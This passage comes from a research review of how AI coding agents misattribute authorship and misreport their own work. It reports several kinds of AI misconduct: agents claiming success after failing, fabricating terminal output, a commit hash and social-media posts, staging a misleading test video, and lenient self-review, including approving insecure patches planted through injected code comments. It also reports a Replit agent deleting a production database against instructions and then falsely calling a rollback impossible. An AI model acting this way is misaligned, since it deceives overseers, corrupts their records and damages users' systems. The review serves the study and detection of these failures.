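Yu and Cui found code informative, while Ghaleb found almost no signal in it, because they used it for different tasks. Ghaleb tried to identify which product wrote a piece of code, whereas Yu and Cui compared the behaviour of related copies to find the original.

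Their method also needs a complete archive. When Yu and Cui removed the true source's history from the 135 queries that had an outside source, the method reported no source in 7. In the other 128, it named another agent without warning that the true source was missing. Yu and Cui therefore caution that matching behaviour does not establish ancestry. The main results cover one function and one kind of planted fault. In a small test with two other kinds of fault, the method solved 9 of 11 queries.

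### What a wrong label costs

Faults are much harder to trace without reliable agent names. Nian and colleagues measured this on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which annotators had identified the responsible agent. A method that read the whole transcript at once named the right agent in 54% of cases when the transcript was intact, but in only 4% when the agents' names were removed. Two methods that searched the transcript in stages never succeeded without the names. Using names recovered from the hidden signals raised accuracy to between 21.5% and 24.5%, still well below the results for intact transcripts.

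Missing labels also distort comparisons between agents and people. Hora and Robbes analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found agent markers on 48,563. They checked 500 marked commits by hand and found no errors, but they counted every unmarked commit as "non-agent". They report that 23% of agent commits added or changed test files, against 13% of the rest. If a share *u* of the "non-agent" commits really came from agents that behaved like the marked ones, the true human rate *h*, in per cent, satisfies 13 = (1 − *u*)*h* + 23*u*. If *u* were 0.3, *h* would be 8.7%, and the real gap would be about 14 percentage points instead of 10. If the unmarked agents behaved differently, the real gap could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

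Comparisons between agents can be wrong even when every commit is credited to the right agent. Ghaleb found that 84% of Devin's commit messages appeared to span several lines, but only 28% did once trailers (metadata lines at the end of a message) were removed. An analyst who left the trailers in would wrongly conclude that Devin tends to write structured messages, a habit that is characteristic of Claude Code.

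Reviewers face the same uncertainty over single changes. Horikawa and colleagues cite a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request with 8,770 added lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. No commit carried an agent's marker, and the evidence doesn't show who was right. A reviewer may mistake a person's work for an agent's and reject it unfairly, or mistake an agent's work for a colleague's and assume, as in the refund example, that the colleague has tried it.

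### Credentials, signatures and identifiers

Horikawa and colleagues advise projects that need to know the author to require a disclosure, such as a trailer, and to check for it automatically before merging. The check can show that the trailer is present, but not that it is accurate.

Giving each agent its own account and key, with only the permissions it needs, would provide firmer evidence. The hosting service could then distinguish the agent's uploads from the developer's, and an administrator could block the agent without locking out the developer. Lu and colleagues took a step toward this by giving their agents bot identities. But a credential identifies only the account that acted, not the model, which the operator may change and the provider may silently replace with a cheaper one. It also stops being useful evidence if the agent can read the developer's key on the same machine, or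 if a dozen subagents share one account.

In an ordinary squash-merge, the hosting service combines the commits of a pull request into one new commit. The old signatures don't cover the new commit, because a signature ties a key to particular content, and the trailers survive only if the new commit's message includes them. Horikawa and colleagues therefore recommend that makers of agents record attribution in a form that survives edits and squash-merges, such as signed metadata, but they did not test a design. The hosting service could, for example, check the original signatures, then sign a record that links the original commits and their signers to the new commit. Such a record would prove which key signed which content, but it could not show whether a person had rewritten the agent's code before signing, or whether the code works.

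Work that passes between agents also needs an identifier for the run, the agent and the source of each piece, and every handoff must preserve it. Yu and Cui kept such records of copied functions but hid them from their method, using them only to check its answers. A real system with these records could look up an origin instead of inferring it. The harness should attach the identifier and authenticate the sender, since anyone who can write to an unauthenticated message channel can alter a plain-text name. Even a complete record shows only how the work passed between agents. If an agent reads another agent's flawed function and writes its own version with the same flaw, the record will correctly identify who wrote the new code but won't show where the mistake began.

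## Models that disown or misjudge their own work

When the record doesn't show who wrote a change, a developer may ask the agent, "Did you write this?" The agent can answer yes or no fluently, but it normally infers the answer from the text in front of it rather than remembering whether it wrote the code.

### Why a model has to infer authorship

A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. A model that writes a function on Monday therefore starts a new session on Tuesday with only the text that the harness supplies. Some harnesses add notes or excerpts from earlier sessions, but the model reads these like any other input.

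Suppose the developer of the refund endpoint opens a new session, pastes in the faulty code and asks who wrote it. The model can look for a familiar style, a clue in the context, such as a name in a log, or a role label if the code is part of the conversation history. All three can mislead it. Ghaleb found little trace of an agent's identity in code alone, git copies names from local settings, and a harness can store text under the wrong role.

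The question is also ambiguous, because the subagent that wrote the refund code may have run on the same model as the agent that now answers. "Yes" would then be true of the model but false of the agent, and a developer trying to find out which session made the mistake would learn little from it.

### Ten models and 2,000 texts

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 2,000 texts.

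In the first task, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it had written a text. Only one text in ten was its own, so its accuracy was

accuracy = 0.1*h* + 0.9(1 − *f*)

where *h* is the share of its own texts that it claimed and *f* the share of other models' texts that it claimed. A model that always answers no has *h* = *f* = 0 and scores 90% without recognising anything. Most of the models scored less than that, and none scored more. The average was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although a longer text offers more evidence of style. The lowest score, 11.4%, is close to the 10% that a model would get by claiming every text.

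GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed to have written a text, even when they had. In one case, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. GLM-4.5 made the opposite error and claimed nearly half of all the texts. When the team asked it "Who are you?" ten times, it answered "Claude" five times, while the other nine models always named the right family.

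In the second task, each model chose the author from a list of all ten models, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Overall accuracy was between 10.3% and 10.9% on the two sets of texts. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, although they had written 40% of each set.

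The models' written reasoning suggests why. They ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini above the rest and tended to credit good writing to them, so their guesses about authorship were partly judgements of quality. They also knew little about recent models, since training data stops some time before a model's release. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as not a real name, on the grounds that the model hadn't come out yet. In another case, it credited a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

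Telling the models which ten candidates might have written the texts made little difference. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship, in which case the answers would understate what the models can detect. The test used prose, not code, and newer models have since appeared.

### Why other studies find self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that several models could recognise their own writing, and later studies supported this. The ability is clearest when a model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models one text at a time, and the ability disappeared. The models' average accuracies were between 39% and 49%, slightly worse than random guessing.

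One likely reason is that choosing between two texts requires no fixed standard. If a model's own writing is even slightly more familiar to it, the model only has to pick the more familiar text. With a single text, it needs a threshold for how familiar the text must be to count as its own. A model that leans towards "no" will often reject its own writing, even if that writing is more familiar to it than other text.

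Zhou and colleagues found that the models do hold such information internally. Using sample texts of known origin, they identified the main directions in a model's final internal state for its own writing, **V**ₛ, and for another author's, **V**ₒ. For a new text with internal state *h*, they then calculated

*E*ₛ = ‖**V**ₛᵀ*h*‖ and *E*ₒ = ‖**V**ₒᵀ*h*‖

If *E*ₛ was larger, their procedure classed the text as the model's own and edited the internal state so that the model would output that answer. Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. Because the calculation determined the answer, the improvement shows that researchers can infer a text's origin from the model's internal state. It doesn't show that the model can identify the origin unaided.

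The same caution applies to *LLM Self-Recognition*, in which Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four small open models as each read short news summaries, some written by the model and some by people at the BBC. The classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 for every model, even when the model saw a summary without the article. None of the summaries in this test came from a different model, so the classifier may have learned to spot machine writing in general.

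Ardoin and colleagues also tried a cruder signal, how improbable each summary was under the model. This separated the model's summaries from the human ones almost perfectly when the original prompt and article were available. Without them, its AUC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52, no better than chance. Code copied from a repository also comes without the conversation that produced it.

A model can react to its own text even when no one asks who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Five open chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each was less uncertain when reading its own replies than any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with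 about 70 billion.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies set different tasks and took the answer from different places.

| Study | Task | Other possible authors | Source of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Claim or disown one text | Nine other models | The model's reply | No model beat "always no" |
| Bai and colleagues | Pick the author from a list | Nine other models | The model's reply | 10.3–10.9% (chance: 10%) |
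| Zhou and colleagues | Claim or disown one text | People or another model | The model's reply | 39–49% (chance: 50%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same task, with edited internal state | People or another model | A calculation on the internal state | 66–88% |
| Ardoin and colleagues | Classify one summary | People | A trained classifier | AUC above 0.98 |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Read replies, with no question about authorship | Four other models | The model's uncertainty | Lower on its own text |

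Models do badly on the single-text task when their reply is the only evidence, as it is when a developer pastes in a function and asks "Did you write this?"

### Putting words in the model's mouth

Recognition may be easier within a conversation, where the model can compare a reply with what led up to it. Researchers test this with a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the assistant's turn. Lindsey used prefills on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experiment had four steps:

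1. The model reads a sentence and a request to say the first word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter replaces its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically calls it an accident.
4. In a second run, the experimenter alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, while it reads the original sentence. The change adds a pattern that represents "bread".

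After the change, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word had less effect, and adding the right pattern only after the planted reply did not have a similar effect. The model's denial therefore depends partly on its internal state before the reply.

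Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they replaced its stored internal state for the request with one from a request about haggis, it wrongly reported that someone else had written the start of its own answer. When they had planted an opening about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting it, because the stored request now matched the planted words. Both effects appeared even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report who wrote the text. The comparison did not use the internal signal of surprise that helps to control the model's uncertainty, so a model can react to its own text through one mechanism and fail to identify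 it through another.

These experiments show that a denial can be based on the model's internal state, but that state reflects what the model was inclined to say, not a record of what it said. The model could therefore disown a reply it produced through an unlikely choice of words, or accept a planted reply that fits its plan. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. The experiment also concerned a single word in the previous turn, which is very different from recognising a function written in last week's session.

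### Agents that disown their coding work

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer passages. They first found harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, then planted text in the model's turn that argued for the opposite. When asked to answer "me" or "not me", Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the planted passages, depending on where the team put them, and none of its own. Under the most favourable prompting, it detected 95% of planted reasoning.

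Claude Opus 4.5 also often returned to its original preference without identifying the text as planted. In other cases, it disowned a passage but kept arguing for the planted choice. An agent's next action is therefore a poor guide to whether it recognises its earlier turns.

On coding work, the results depended heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues showed models records of agents working on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at telling its own attempts from other models', though it did little better than chance on ordinary chats. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful attempts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. The team suggests that these models partly confuse who wrote something with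 who deserves credit or blame for it. This is a serious weakness when tracing faults, because developers mostly ask who wrote code after it has failed.

Models also rarely point out, unprompted, that they didn't write a message attributed to them. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, the team replaced earlier assistant turns and asked the model only to continue. Only two of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. An agent that continues without comment has therefore not confirmed that it wrote the earlier messages.

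### Leniency towards its own work

Although models often fail to identify their own work, they judge it differently from other work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks that included writing code and handling email. In the neutral condition, the model reviewed work that a user presented in a new conversation. In the others, the work was in the model's own earlier turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

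Models rated the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, researchers planted comments in code repositories with instructions to write insecure code, then kept only the patches that followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after sending the document itself.

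In the coding test, leniency raised the ratings of faulty patches most, so setting a stricter threshold would not fully correct for it. When the patch was presented in a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

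Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings, which typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. The model was usually most lenient when it really had written the work. Copying another model's patch into its turn often produced much less leniency or none.

Khullar and colleagues conclude that models must recognise their own answers in some way. Bai and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that self-recognition was unlikely to be the main reason models favour their own writing. Both groups can be right about what they measured. Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that a model's uncertainty can be lower on its own text through a mechanism separate from the one behind its explicit answers. Something similar could make a model review its own work more leniently without letting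 it identify the author, though nobody has shown that it does.

A developer can easily miss this bias if the test set consists of fixed patches written by others, because the reviewing model may do well on those and still judge its own code too leniently in use. Moving the review into a new conversation avoids most of the effect, but the model has to process the code again. For the refund endpoint, that would mean starting a fresh review instead of asking the subagent whether its code was ready to merge. The tests used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in a long coding session remains unknown.

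### Prejudice about named models

A model's name on the work may matter more than the words "you wrote this". In September 2026, a researcher published a small experiment in which three open models reviewed the same Python code labelled with different supposed authors. Each model could merge the code or test it first. Testing took three minutes and merging a bug wasted two hours, so merging without testing made sense only if the chance of a bug was below 3/120, or 2.5%.

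The names changed decisions, but their effects differed among the three reviewers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious when the code carried any name, and most cautious when that name was "an external assistant". Names from Google's Gemma family switched 34 of gpt-oss-120b's 126 decisions from merging to testing. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured code attributed to Claude and was least favourable to code attributed to its own family. With English instructions, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's probability of merging by 0.19, although invented names also raised it by about 0.08. With Polish instructions, the increase for Claude was only 0.03. The reviewers did not favour models from their own country, and they did not rank the names in the same order.

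This is weak evidence about coding agents in use. The results cover 63 pairs of correct and faulty programs, a person checked only ten of them, and the reviewing models could not reason before answering. Khullar and colleagues also asked for ratings rather than a choice between merging and testing, and didn't compare named products this way. Still, a reviewing model doesn't need the author's name to find a bug, so a harness could leave the name out. That would also stop a wrong name in the git history from influencing the review.

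### What a denial is worth

Some systems give a model records of earlier sessions, but the model may deny having those too. In August 2026, a developer told an assistant with an external memory that she had completed a course. The assistant replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. The developer had saved the full input to the model, which included her message about the course from six days before, labelled as part of an earlier conversation.

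A search of 88 calls with stored memories found only this one denial, though it may have missed others. A single anecdote can't establish a rate. The model may have overlooked the message in a long input or repeated a stock phrase about having no memory. It may also have treated the supplied text as something other than memory, in which case its statement was true of the model itself but not of the whole system. The developer also considered deliberate concealment, but had the least evidence for it. She could identify the error only because she had kept the input.

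How much a denial should change a developer's mind depends on how often the model would make it in each case:

odds after the denial = odds before × *P*(denial | someone else wrote it) / *P*(denial | the model wrote it)

A model's denial that it wrote a text is evidence that someone else did only if the model disowns others' work more often than its own. In Wang and colleagues' preference test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned up to 35% of planted passages and none of its own, so a denial was strong evidence. On coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, so its denial was almost no evidence. The same is true of GPT-5's denials about single texts. Few developers will have measured how often their own model disowns its own work and others' work with their prompt and kind of task. Without those rates, a bare "I did not write that" deserves very little weight.

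A model's claim that it wrote something is also unreliable, as GLM's answers and the planted word "bread" show. Saved requests and responses are better evidence because a developer can search them for the disputed code. If no such record exists, the author remains unknown, even if the model claims or denies writing the code.

A denial can still be useful if it comes with a reason that someone can check. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to unusual tags in the messages it disowned. Wang and colleagues found that the tags were real, though visible only in the raw requests. Their testing software, not GPT-5.2, had inserted the tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages. Removing them changed how often models disowned the text.

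## Reports of success that the system's state contradicts

An agent's closing report is often the only account of its work that a person reads. In the refund example, the agent reported "Refund endpoint added and verified", although no money had moved. Studies that compare such reports with the state of the system find very different rates of false claims. In one group of tasks, fewer than 1 in 200 claims of success were false, and in another about 7 in 10 were. The difference is partly due to the models, and partly to the task and whether anyone else can check the result.

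### Four ways a report becomes false

Suppose a support agent has to refund an order and reports that it has done so. The report can be false for four reasons.

| What went wrong | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never acted | It never called the payment service | The trace, which contains no such call |
| The action failed and the agent missed the error | The service refused, but a filter on the output hid the refusal | The unfiltered output |
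| A later step undid the action | The refund went through, then a clean-up script cancelled it | The state at the end of the run |
| The tool accepted a wrong change | The agent refunded another customer's order, and the service returned "success" | The state, compared with the request |

A full trace exposes a missing call or a hidden error. But when a later step undoes the work or a tool accepts a wrong change, every call in the trace may have succeeded, so someone has to check the system's state.

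Agents sometimes make up both an action and its result. The data company Surge AI had professional programmers study failed attempts at real software problems. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, wrote commands in its reasoning and made up the terminal's output. In that output, the line it wanted to edit was number 365, then 364, then 362. The real number was 440. The agent eventually admitted that it had failed, so its final report did not mislead anyone about the outcome.

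An agent can miss an error by trying to keep a tool's output short. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for errors and style problems in code. The agent kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". One line remained, which recorded 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." But the linter prints the same summary line whether or not it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

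A developer tested a browser agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, by having it log in to a practice website. The agent entered the username and password and clicked the login button. It correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked, but then clicked that link and logged itself out. The page now showed "Login" again, and the agent cited this as proof that it had logged in.

This happened in 34 of 89 runs, but the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%. After the developer inserted three harmless links above the logout link, it happened in none of 26 further runs. The agent had been clicking the first item on the page, and that item no longer logged it out. It was no better at recognising that it was finished. The developer cannot repeat the test because the company that hosted the model has since withdrawn it.

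Tools can also accept changes that the rules forbid. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the airline's written policy allows the cancellation, which the agent has to check itself. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of failed runs left the database in the wrong state without any tool errors.

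### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* has the largest count of false successes. It covers 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed in 1,730 runs.

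Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person checked 200 of the labels, excluding ambiguous cases, and agreed with 91.5% of them.

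False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims or correct them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only one of the three sets of tasks with this feature and produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks may also differ from the rest in other ways that matter.

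The models differed just as widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen produced long written reasoning but tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In AppWorld, Advani's second source, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and similar tasks. They then record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so their wording doesn't need to be interpreted. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two recorded "success" whenever they recorded anything.

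False claims of success were most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where they made up 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls, while those that admitted failure averaged 37.

The developer of the browser test also ran two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on each of four tasks. In these 160 runs, a program compared the final page with a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. It found 64 successes and 91 failures that the agent had reported as successes. The other five runs reached the step limit and ended without the agent reporting an outcome, and no agent reported failure in any run.

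Neither model was more reliable overall. Both logged in correctly every time, and both failed nearly every run of two other tasks, one of which involved counting elements on a page. On a task to delete items until one was left, Mistral Small falsely reported success 12 times and gpt-oss-120b twice.

Honest reports became common when the failure was easy to see. In a separate test, the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, which brought the login page back. Mistral Small reported this in 18 of 20 runs. These results come from one person's experiment with a few small tasks, but they suggest that an agent's honesty about obvious failures is weak evidence that it will be honest about less visible ones.

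### What a claim of success is worth

The share of failures that an agent reports as successes doesn't directly answer a reader's question, which is how likely a claim of success is to be true. That depends on how much more often the agent claims success when it has succeeded:

worth of the claim = *P*(claim | success) / *P*(claim | failure)

If the ratio is 1, the claim gives no information about success. Otherwise, the reader multiplies the earlier odds of success by the ratio, as with an agent's denial of authorship.

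In the airline tasks, agents succeeded in 1,404 runs and failed in 393. At a rate of 45%, they would have falsely claimed success in about 177 of the failed runs. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 11% of their claims were false (177 of 1,581).

About 177 of the 393 failures (45%) ended in a false claim of success. If all 1,404 successful runs also ended in a claim of success, about 177 of 1,581 claims were false, which is again 11%. The false share would be higher if some successful agents made no clear claim. It would be about 15% if all the ambiguous messages in failed runs counted as claims.

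Readers can apply the same calculation to the other tasks. The AppWorld figures cover only runs in which the agent recorded a status, and only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure.

| Tasks | Successes | Failures | False claims | Worth of a claim | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 29 | 0.4% |
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 2.2 | 11% |
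| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 424 | 2.1 | 12% |
| AppWorld | 589 | 1,879 | 1,425 | 1.3 | 71% |
| Browser | 64 | 96 | 91 | 1.05 | 59% |

The last column depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the agent. If an agent's claims of success were as strong evidence as in the airline tasks, but it succeeded in only 30% of its runs, about half of those claims would be false. A team that moves an agent from easy work to hard work should therefore expect more false reports, even if the agent is no more likely to claim success when it fails.

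An admission of failure can be much better evidence than a claim of success. All 454 "fail" entries in the AppWorld data were correct. Two AppWorld designs never recorded "fail", so their claims had a worth of exactly 1, and an operator would have learned nothing from reading the field.

### Judges that believe the report

One common remedy is to have an LLM judge read the run and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani used AUROC (the same measure as the AUC above, where 0.5 is chance) to score how well each judge told false successes from genuine ones.

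Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest score of any judge, 0.640, when Advani removed the agent's final message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Giving judges a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, or the full task specification did not raise any of them above 0.640.

Confident wording seems to be a large part of the problem. Advani found that three judges gave runs that ended with a claim of completion average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure. It makes sense to take an admission seriously, but the judges also took the claims of completion seriously and gave too little weight to the tool calls in the same text.

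The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, doesn't show that they are bad at detecting false success there. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but gave them only failed runs, some with a false claim of success and some with an honest report. The right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have had no reason to rate the two groups differently and would have scored about 0.5.

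Simple text classifiers did better on tau2-bench. They count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which are typical of false successes. On tasks absent from their training data, they scored about 0.83 and took about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor. A fine-tuned neural model with 184 million parameters did no better.

On AppWorld, a classifier given the sequence of calls scored 0.95, but it too only had to separate false successes from failures that the agent reported as failures. An operator can already do that by reading the status field. The score does not measure how well the classifier separates false successes from real ones, which is harder and more useful.

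The tau2-bench classifiers scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. When a classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

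The evaluation is also partly circular, because Advani used the wording of the last message to decide which failures were false successes, and the classifiers then learned from that wording. A version trained without the last message still scored 0.92, so the circularity can't explain the whole result. But that score is similar to those from the easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in both training and test data.

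Advani also claims that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. The published figures don't support this comparison, because they imply that the two were tested on samples with very different shares of false successes. That share equals the share of runs flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. It is 0.10 × 0.50/0.72, or 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58/0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of them, so the judge's recall of 13% is not as poor as it looks. The AUROC scores are still evidence in the classifier's favour, since they don't depend on how common false successes are.

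A judge can do much better when it checks each statement against the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a coding agent's report into claims and compares each one with the trace. On 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, it found 87% of those that people had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

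This result doesn't contradict Advani's, since the model is newer and the task is different. The people who supplied the correct answers worked from the same traces as the detector, and the test left out claims that couldn't be checked against the traces. The detector is therefore good at finding reports that don't match their traces. If a tool returned "success" after changing the wrong record, the report and the trace could agree and both be wrong.

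### False reports in coding work

Data from real coding sessions suggest that false reports are common, though how common depends on what counts as one. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own work. The count excludes false reports that developers never noticed or fixed without comment.

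Such episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That trend is weaker than it appears, because misreporting is more common in command-line sessions than in code editors, and command-line sessions became more numerous over the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

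Yang and colleagues drew a random sample from one of the same two collections of sessions rather than relying on complaints. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This measure is much broader than false success because it includes reports with a wrong file count or an unproven explanation, even if the task succeeded. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in companies' private projects.

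In two other studies, agents rarely invented test results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks with hidden tests. The logs could be checked for test runs for two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study confirmed a few cases in which an agent said it had completed the work but the hidden tests failed. In one of these cases, the agent had also written that its own tests were failing because a package was missing.

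In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small repositories that offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. An agent that did this 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not doing it in any of 12 runs. Parikh also compared each final message with the log of commands to find agents that claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did.

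These findings are compatible if most false reports exaggerate real work. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, Yang and colleagues classed 69% as overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from an older version and the new one had not started.

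Correcting such a report took a median of three more messages from the user and a median of about six minutes of recorded agent activity. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

#### The phantom commit

*Six ways our four-agent system tried to lie to itself* (Dutch AI Agents, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which four agents shared a small budget and sent each other messages. One agent reported that it had created a file and gave the commit identifier "abc123def456". The file didn't exist, and the identifier wasn't in the git history. The message included a note in Dutch that the commit was simulated. Four seconds later, the same agent wrote that it could not do the task.

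This account of an AI agent's false reports warrants caution because the post is itself signed by one of the agents, "claude (Opus 4.7)". The post also describes the project's repository as public in one place and private in another, so outsiders may not be able to check the evidence.

The post does give a plausible cause for another of the system's failures, in which an agent invented posts on X. The agent's instructions promised it live access to posts there, but the program that called the model had not given it a search tool. When the other agents demanded proof, it supplied more detail, including longer identifiers and precise numbers of likes. Dutch AI Agents recommends telling agents that "I cannot do X" is an acceptable answer. In the experiment on suspect tool results described earlier, permission to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers, which supports this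 recommendation.

#### The staged video

Asking an agent for evidence doesn't help if the agent produces that evidence itself. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Codex in mid-2025 to find which commit had introduced a user interface bug. After several impossible or wrong answers, Codex named a plausible commit and reported that it had written a test to confirm it.

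Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex wrongly said it lacked permission and offered a recording from a browser controlled by test code. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found no such difference. Codex had built an artificial environment that produced the expected result.

Luu still asks agents for videos and finds that they reduce false bug reports, particularly when other agents separately examine the video and the code that produced it. In the 2025 case, the video was misleading because Codex both made the claim and controlled the test conditions.

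#### The rollback that worked

Agents can also falsely report that something is impossible. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that "the rollback did work".

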